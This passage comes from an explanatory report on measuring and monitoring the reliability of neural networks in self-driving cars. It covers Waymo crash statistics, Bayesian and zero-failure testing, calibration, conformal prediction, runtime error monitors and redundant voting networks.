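|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Head-on crash in which an airbag deploys | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |
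| Fatal crash | Not given | Not given | Too few miles |

The difference in serious crashes is too large to be due to chance. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to 8.8, which is still 85% below the human figure. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. The distance RAND calculated is enough only if there are no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

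Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. That is a reduction of 100% in each city, but the same percentage can mean very different things.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

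A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had the same clean record in Atlanta. In its June update, Waymo (2026) claimed statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. An analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly answers this objection by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

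An independent comparison also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. In *Rise of the machines*, a study of reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but it avoids comparing human crashes with every scrape that a robotaxi company must report. They could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage.

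The IIHS sample is small, with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The study counts minor crashes as well as serious ones, so its 68% figure does not contradict Waymo's 95% figure.

All these figures describe the whole car, including its conventional software, several kinds of sensor and remote assistants, so they do not give a failure rate for any neural network in it. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

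Even this record is far too short for an aviation target. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. With no failures, those hours would support a claimed failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 200 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Reliability as a weighted sum

A single failure rate hides the conditions in which a network fails. Engineers can divide the possible inputs into cells, such as types of weather, and weight the failure probability in each cell by how often that cell occurs in use:

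failure probability = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure probability in the cell).

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sum, with one cell for every possible input. A network with fixed weights gets each input either right or wrong, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this the generalisation error, and safety engineers call it the probability of failure on demand.

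Suppose a pedestrian detector operates in three conditions.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |
| Rain | 0.09 | 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |
| Night snow | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 74% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

Night snow makes up 1% of use but causes about 74% of the failures. Halving the failure probability in night snow would reduce the overall failure rate by 37%, compared with only 7% for halving it on clear days. An ordinary test set of a thousand images drawn from the operational profile may barely show the problem, because it would contain about ten images of night snow and the detector has a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

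Engineers can collect extra images of rare conditions and correct for the excess with the cells' weights. But the images within each cell still have to be typical of that cell, and a thousand images of one snowy street provide little evidence about other streets.

Dividing the inputs into cells does not reduce the total amount of testing. To show an overall failure probability below 10⁻⁴, engineers still need about 30,000 passes on inputs drawn from the operational profile. Showing the same for each of the 240 combinations of road, weather, light and occlusion in the earlier example would take 7.2 million. But cells help engineers locate failures and recalculate the overall failure probability when the conditions of use change.

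### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a network before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them combine a prior belief, based on how they developed the network, with its record in operation. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. They seldom have good reasons for such a detailed belief, and if they fill the gaps with a standard formula, the result can be dangerously optimistic.

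Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. It then uses the least favourable complete belief consistent with that partial one. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to neural networks.

| Step | What engineers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Set the target | Derive the network's allowable failure probability from that of the whole system | They know how often the network and its backup fail together |
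| State the prior belief | Use evidence from development and verification | The evidence justifies their degree of confidence |
| Collect operating data | Count demands and failures | Demands are independent, the operational profile and network stay the same, and people notice every failure |
| Update the belief | Calculate the lowest confidence that fits the prior belief and the data | All the assumptions above hold |

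Suppose the engineers have confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and need it to be at most *p*, which is larger than ε. The least favourable belief puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a good network is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a bad network is most likely to have one. After *n* demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

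confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and *p* = 10⁻³, about 830 demands without a failure raise the confidence from 90% to 95%, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 3,000 to reach 95%. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. If the evidence from development justified only 50% confidence, the same 830 demands would raise it to 68%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,270.

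The method also cannot raise confidence in a target if the prior belief is about that same target. If *p* equals ε, the two powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at θ, however long the network runs without failure. In the worst case, the network's failure probability is either exactly at the target or just above it, and testing cannot distinguish the two. Engineers who are already 90% confident in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still need 830 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

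The independence assumption is doubtful for consecutive camera images. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, so a minute of video contains far fewer than 1,800 independent trials. Zhao and colleagues expect the effect of dependence to be negligible when failures are rare, but they call for further study. Counting each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial would be safer than counting each image.

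### Where the prior belief could come from

Zhao and colleagues divide the generalisation error into three parts. The Bayes error is what remains for the best possible classifier, for instance because people disagree about what an image shows. The approximation error arises if the chosen architecture cannot represent that classifier. The estimation error arises if training does not find the best network that the architecture can represent. They argue that good development could justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are zero, much as work under DO-178C can justify some confidence that a program has no faults.

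The comparison is weak because engineers can't measure these errors directly. Zhao and colleagues cite research on training methods that reach the lowest possible loss, but a network can reach that loss on its training images and still fail on new ones, so its estimation error need not be zero. They acknowledge that linking most development activities to a number is still an open problem.

The worked example takes the prior belief from formal verification. It treats all possible inputs as points on a line, and a verifier proves that the network is robust around some of them. If every part of the line is equally likely in use, and the verified neighbourhoods cover all but a share ε of it, the failure probability is at most ε. This assumes that the verifier is correct and that all inputs in a neighbourhood have the same true label. Engineers express their doubt about these assumptions by choosing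 θ below 1.

The example does not extend to images. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a neighbourhood with a radius of two steps covers about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible images. The verified neighbourhoods also cover almost no real photographs, so the calculated ε is practically 1, which is not useful as a prior belief.

Generalisation bounds are another possible source. These are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds must hold for every network the architecture allows, so they become looser as the number of weights grows. For networks with more weights than training examples, they often allow an error rate above 100%.

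Some newer bounds are tighter because they take into account how much information the trained weights contain. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy bounded the error rate at about 16% for a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups and had a measured error of about 3%. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound for ImageNet, but it only guaranteed an error rate below 96.5%. Lotfi and colleagues extended such results to language models in 2024. These bounds help explain why networks generalise, but they are far too loose for safety targets. Testing on new data gives a much tighter bound: 10,000 new images classified without a mistake limit the error rate to 0.03%. Both methods assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

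### A proposed certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a method that it claims can reach much lower failure rates. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that a network must withstand. The developer would then estimate the failure probability without access to the weights, and the network would pass if an upper bound on that probability was below the authority's limit. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the measurement of that risk, and others can repeat the test.

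The measurement starts with an image that the network classifies correctly. A program creates many randomly disturbed versions of it and, for each, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the program uses the distribution's tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong class. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

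The paper's example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Levy and Perl describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate for this system. Four of the procedure's assumptions would cause problems at such a low rate.

The normal distribution has to hold far beyond the range of the data. A value with a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 1,000 values rarely includes any beyond four. If one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a different kind of error, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, and the sampled values could still look normally distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that an undetected weakness of this kind could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

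The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1, a margin *t* with 99% confidence requires

n = ln 100 ÷ (2t²).

A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion trials for the same confidence, because it uses the fact that no failures occurred. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it for their own example.

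The procedure also starts only from correctly classified images. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could therefore get an excellent result if disturbances rarely affect the other 95%. The failure rate certified for a braking system would have to include these misses.

Finally, the limit is per hour, while the procedure measures a probability per disturbed image. At 30 images per second, an hour contains 108,000 images. If every missed image counted as a failure, the limit would be about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A car can often tolerate missing a pedestrian in one image if it detects her in the next, so converting a per-image probability to an hourly failure rate requires a model of the whole braking system.

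The method may still be useful when the required failure rate is less strict. In tests with small changes to text, its robustness estimates differed from exact values by at most 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare two networks, but an error that large is 1.7 million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

### When the operational profile is wrong

All these calculations depend on the operational profile, which engineers usually have to estimate. Suppose the share of night snow in the example rises from 1% to 5%, and clear days fall from 90% to 86%. The same network's failure probability then rises almost fourfold, from 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻³. Engineers can recalculate the total for a new profile only if they know the failure probability in each cell, not just the overall rate.

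Reweighting does not work for conditions missing from the data. The cities in an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data had no appreciable snowfall, so those miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Zhao and colleagues regard changes in the profile as a major challenge for any argument based on past operation. They suggest restricting a new system at first and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates, which also limits how quickly the profile can change.

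### When the test labels are wrong

Counting failures requires knowing the correct answers, but the people who label test images make mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test with 30,000 images contains about 30 wrong labels, while a detector with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would make about three errors. Unless the labels are corrected, the detector will appear about ten times worse than it is.

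A wrong label is easy to fix when the network is right, because engineers need to recheck only the 33 or so images where the network and the label disagree. Mistakes shared by the labellers and the network are more dangerous. If both missed the same pedestrians, one in every 1,000, the network would pass all 30,000 tests, and the engineers would claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ when the true value was 10⁻³. Such errors are plausible because a person in dark clothes at night is hard for both to see. To find them, engineers have to recheck images where the network and the label agree, or compare the labels with data from a different sensor, such as a laser scanner.

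### When the network changes

The zero-failure rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, so strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the count of failure-free trials to zero.

Waymo's statistics combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If it had replaced its software every month, each release would have driven about 17 million. Human drivers would have about 3.5 serious crashes over that distance, so a release with none would be only just distinguishable from them. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only 0.18 deaths over the same distance, so a month without a death would provide almost no evidence of how the release's fatality rate compares with theirs. Waymo assesses each new release separately before using it.

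Engineers can carry over some evidence by comparing the old and new networks directly. If the new network fails on an input that the old one got right, their outputs must differ. Therefore

failure probability of the new network ≤ failure probability of the old network + probability that their outputs differ.

Measuring how often the outputs differ requires no labels, so engineers can use millions of recorded images. If the outputs match on 3 million independent images drawn from the operational profile, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that they differ on at most one image in a million. But a retrained network's outputs rarely match its predecessor's that closely. In the earlier example, where retraining corrected errors on 250 of 10,000 images and introduced errors on 150, the outputs differ on at least 4% of images, so even if the old network had made no errors in testing, that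 would guarantee little about the new one.

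## Can a network's errors be detected while it runs?

Testing can show how often a car's neural network is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the image it is currently processing. Engineers therefore use a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing the car, before an error causes an accident.

### Why conventional diagnostics miss these errors

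Safety-critical computers already run diagnostics, but these may not catch a network's mistakes, such as when a pedestrian detector draws a correct box around a parked van but none around a man bending over a pram.

| Diagnostic | How it works | What it detects | Result for the missed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Recalculates a number from the stored weights and compares it with the original | A hardware fault that has changed a weight | Pass, because the weights are intact |
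| Range check | Compares the output with fixed limits | Impossible values, such as a box outside the image | Pass, because the van's box is plausible |
| Watchdog | Raises an alarm unless the program reports back in time | A program that has crashed or got stuck | Pass, because the output arrived on time |

Diagnostics that check the computation cannot detect a network's error when the computation itself is correct. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that such diagnostics typically target random hardware faults, while software faults are systematic. They argue that a network's errors nevertheless resemble random ones, because engineers cannot predict how the network will respond when a pedestrian moves slightly in the image. They therefore propose using as a diagnostic an uncertainty estimate, a number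 that reflects how likely the network is to be wrong.

The simplest such estimate is the network's own confidence in its output. This does not work directly for the missed man, because detectors normally discard low-confidence candidate boxes, leaving no box to check. A monitor would have to examine the discarded candidates or assess the whole image. Classifiers are easier to monitor because they give an answer for every image.

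### Calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces a score *z* for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in a class = exp(z of that class) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all classes.

With a score of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.95. The formula does not guarantee that this is the probability of the prediction being correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a network calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

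The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. The following example has 1,000 predictions.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
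| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 0.79 | | 0.06 |

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help a monitor find errors. If this network gave every prediction a confidence of 0.79, its ECE would be zero, but a monitor could not use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.80, and 83% of the 900 clear-day predictions and 53% of the 100 snow predictions are correct. The overall accuracy is 80%, so these predictions add nothing to the ECE, even though the network is dangerously overconfident in snow. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*,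 warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number *T*, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of training. With *T* = 2, the scores 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

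Temperature scaling never changes the network's answer, because the highest score stays the highest. With two classes, it also keeps the images in the same order of confidence. A monitor that raises an alarm below some confidence can therefore catch the same errors with the same false alarms before and after scaling, although scaling makes the threshold easier to interpret.

### Deep ensembles

An ensemble of networks can reveal uncertainty that a single network's output doesn't show. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their outputs. Suppose the five networks' outputs for the probability of a pedestrian are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10. Most of the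 networks are confident, but because they disagree, the average is only 0.60, which indicates uncertainty.

The disadvantage of an ensemble is that the car has to run five networks on every image. It also gives no warning when all five confidently make the same mistake, which happens often enough to be a problem for redundancy in general.

### What happens when conditions change

Engineers calibrate a network on images they already have, but a monitor matters most in conditions those images represent poorly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on corrupted images like those in ImageNet-C in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Temperature scaling worked well under slight distortion, but its ECE rose significantly as the distortion became stronger. Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit of fifty. Single networks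 with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage does not come from size alone.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the ECE of older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while that of the recent ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

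This improvement is partly a coincidence. A change in conditions tends to make networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which offsets the initial underconfidence. If engineers have already corrected the underconfidence, the same change makes the network overconfident, so in some conditions a car's confidence estimates would be more accurate without the correction. For EVA, another of the recent networks, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of distortion.

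Correcting a network's confidence estimates can also have no effect. In tests of networks for satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 under cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the scaling used only clear images. Ensembles helped, but large calibration errors remained.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on real changes in conditions. The researchers trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on changes such as a different hospital scanner. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, whichever correction the researchers used. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images improved single networks' calibration under the new conditions, but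 often worsened it under the original ones. In ensembles, it often worsened calibration under the new conditions too. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration separately for each condition in the operational design domain, and they cannot assume that a method that works for a single network will work for an ensemble.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can measure a network's calibration, but the measurement guarantees nothing about the next image. Conformal prediction does provide a guarantee, regardless of the network's quality. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, for example 90% if the permitted error rate, α, is 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

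| Step | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect calibration data | *n* labelled images that the network has not trained on | 99 images |
| 2. Score each image | 1 minus the confidence in the true class | A confidence of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2 |
| 3. Find the threshold *q* | Sort the scores in ascending order and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up | The 90th score, say 0.70 |
| 4. Form the prediction set for a new image | Include every class with a score of at most *q* | Every class with a confidence of at least 0.30 |

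If the confidence for a new image is 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "traffic cone", the prediction set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the set contains more than one class.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and in that case the set contains the true class. In general, if no two scores are equal,

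1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true class ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. It holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network produces sets too large to be of much use.

Strict targets require a lot of data here too. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the score required in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set has to include every class. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ would require about a billion images.

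### What the guarantee averages over

A conformal predictor's 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images, but engineers normally collect only one calibration set. With 100 calibration images and a target of 90%, about 46% of the resulting predictors include the true class less than 90% of the time, and about 10% do so less than 86% of the time, according to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the standard guarantee for this reason. Engineers can reduce the risk by using more calibration images, or they can set a stricter threshold so that the predictor meets the target with a stated confidence.

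The average over new images is harder to deal with. Coverage is the share of images for which the prediction set contains the true class. Suppose the prediction sets have the following coverage in the three weather conditions from the reliability example.

| Condition | Share of use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 91% |
| Rain | 9% | 85% |
| Night snow | 1% | 45% |
| Average | | 90% |

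The guarantee holds even though the set misses the true class more than half the time in night snow. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that coverage can be poor for the unusual groups that cause the most concern. A 90% guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. An exact camera image almost never occurs twice, so the data contain no direct evidence of how often the set is right for that image. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that when the inputs vary continuously and the output is a number, such as a distance, a method with this guarantee would have to give infinitely large sets.

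Engineers can calibrate separately for each group, for example using 99 images of night snow. The guarantee then holds on average within the group, but not necessarily for a particular street or pedestrian, and the car has to identify each image's group. Other methods aim for approximately correct coverage for each input. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes methods that improve the score from those that give more weight to calibration examples similar to the new input. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives lower bounds on coverage for individual inputs that hold with a chosen probability. The practical version assumes an estimator with a known error limit for every input, which engineers would have to justify even for rare scenes.

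Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, test how much coverage varies by training a second classifier to predict whether the prediction set for an input contains the true class. If it predicts better than a constant 90%, coverage must differ between inputs. The method gives a lower bound on the average deviation from 90%, so a small value may only mean that the second classifier is weak. The average can also hide a large deviation in a rare condition. In the weather example, the average is only 1.8 percentage points, although coverage in night snow is 45 points too low.

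When conditions change, the argument about ranks no longer applies. If night snow rises to 5% of use and clear days fall to 86%, average coverage drops to about 88%, and coverage on snowy nights is 45%. Engineers can correct for a known change by reweighting the calibration images. As with failure rates, this works only for conditions that those images include.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether the input resembles the training data. A classifier's confidence is not a reliable way to do this, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network knows, even if none of them fits. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters from a different dataset. Most of the methods they tested confidently classified the letters as digits.

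Some detectors measure how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unusual. Houben and colleagues noted in 2021 that few researchers had tested such methods on object detection, the pedestrian detector's task.

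Researchers often grade detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 25% at that threshold, and an AUROC of 99% corresponds to about 5%.

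The results also depend on how different the unfamiliar inputs are. Letters are a far shift for a network trained on digits. A person on an electric scooter would be a near shift for a network trained to recognise cyclists and pedestrians. Near shifts are harder to detect because much of the image resembles the training data. Good results on one kind of shift do not carry over to another. Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Temperature scaling gave the most uncertain outputs, as desired, although it had done worse than ensembles on distorted photographs.

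Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag correct outputs and miss errors. The network may correctly recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume that never appeared in training, and it may miss an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day. In the reliability example, an alarm for every image of night snow would catch 74% of the failures. But the network handles 95% of those snow images correctly, so only one alarm in 20 would coincide with an error. The alarm can still be useful because it signals that the car has left the conditions in which engineers measured the failure rate.

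Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest judging an uncertainty estimate by the share of errors it detects, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage, rather than by how realistic the estimate is. They would measure this share separately for each type of error, since missing a pedestrian matters more than drawing a box at a slightly wrong angle.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network makes 100 errors in a million camera frames. A monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct outputs.

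| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network right | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alarm in 527 is real. At 30 frames per second, a million frames take a little over nine hours. Over that time the monitor raises an average of 1.5 false alarms per second, which is too many for a car to brake for each one.

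On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, 95% of the monitor's alarms would be real. In real driving, correct outputs are 10,000 times more common than errors, so false alarms on even a small percentage of them would outnumber all the errors. Developers who report only the result on a balanced test set make the monitor look far more useful than it would be on the road.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more errors. If the monitor's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, it catches only about 21 of the 100 errors when the threshold is high enough that half of its alarms are real.

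### Waiting for several frames

Engineers can also require an alarm in three consecutive frames before the car responds. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 125 in a million. But the rule would also miss more errors. The chance of catching an error that lasts exactly three frames falls from 95% in a single frame to 0.95³, or 86%, and the rule cannot confirm an error that lasts only one or two frames.

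But consecutive frames are not independent. A reflection in a puddle that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing in the next frame.

| | Independent frames | 90% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on single frames, per million | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Frames that complete three false alarms in a row, per million | 125 | 40,500 |

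Even if the car treats each uninterrupted run of flagged frames as one alarm and ignores runs shorter than three frames, about 4,050 alarms remain, or one every eight seconds. Waiting for three frames removes brief flickers but not false alarms that last as long as the scene does.

It also does not help with lasting errors that the monitor does not detect. The 100 errors could be 100 separate, brief misses or a single pedestrian whom the network misses for more than three seconds. If the network's confidence stays high throughout, a monitor based on that confidence will flag none of those frames. As with failure rates, engineers therefore need to count per encounter as well as per frame.

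### The figures a safety argument needs

| Figure | Definition | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | Share of the network's errors that raise no alarm | Run the monitor on the network's actual errors, separately for each type of error and each condition | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that raise an alarm | Run the monitor on images drawn from the operational profile | 5%, or 5,400 per hour |
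| Delay | Time from the first wrong output to the alarm | Measure it on the car's own computer, including any wait for further frames | 0.07 seconds for three frames, plus computing time |
| Dependence | How far the monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the network | Compare how often it fails when the network is wrong and when it is right | Not known from the other figures |

Measuring a monitor's missed-error rate takes many labeled frames because errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of errors, engineers need it to catch all of 59 independent errors, according to the zero-failure rule. At one error per 10,000 frames, they have to label about 590,000 frames to find that many. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 errors and about 3 million frames. Engineers could create errors more quickly by adding artificial fog, but the result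 would apply only to errors in artificial fog.

Delay matters because the car keeps moving. At 50 km/h, it travels 93 centimetres while the monitor waits for the second and third frames. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that running a network several times per image adds to the delay unless the car has enough computers to do the runs in parallel.

Dependence determines how much the monitor reduces the risk:

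probability of an undetected error = probability of an error × probability of no alarm when there is an error.

With the figures from the example, this is 10⁻⁴ × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. Engineers have to measure the 5% on the network's own errors, because a monitor that works well on most images may still fail on the ones that the network gets wrong, particularly if it uses the same camera or the network's own confidence. For example, both the network and the monitor may miss a man in a dark coat in front of a dark wall. Engineers also have to measure the missed-error rate again after retraining the network, even if they have not changed the monitor.

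## Why do redundant networks tend to fail together?

Engineers usually guard against a component breaking by installing more than one. This also protects a neural network against a broken chip, but it protects much less against errors the network has learned, because a second network often gets the same inputs wrong. For example, a monitor may miss the same man in a dark coat that the network it checks has missed.

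### Two out of three

In two-out-of-three voting, three components process the same input and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each component is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³, so the system fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

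If *p* is 0.01, this is about 0.0003, an improvement by a factor of 34. Voting doesn't change the error rate if the components are wrong half the time, and raises it if they are wrong more often.

Now suppose the three components are copies of one pedestrian detector and receive the same camera image. They have the same weights, so they produce the same output. If the network misses the man bending over the pram, all three copies miss him and the vote doesn't catch the error. The system fails on 1% of inputs, as often as a single copy.

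Identical copies sometimes help in conventional software. The review *Modelling software design diversity* cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. They tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused, because many bugs appear only when the operating system and other programs are in a particular state. A pedestrian detector's output normally depends only on the image, so running a second copy a moment later doesn't help.

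Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. If a share β of each component's failures has a cause that affects all three, the system fails with a probability of about

βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

If each of three networks errs with probability *p* = 0.01, and all three share a fraction β = 10% of those errors, the probability that at least two err together is about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent errors. Identical copies share all their learned errors, so β is 100% for those errors.

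### Programs by different authors

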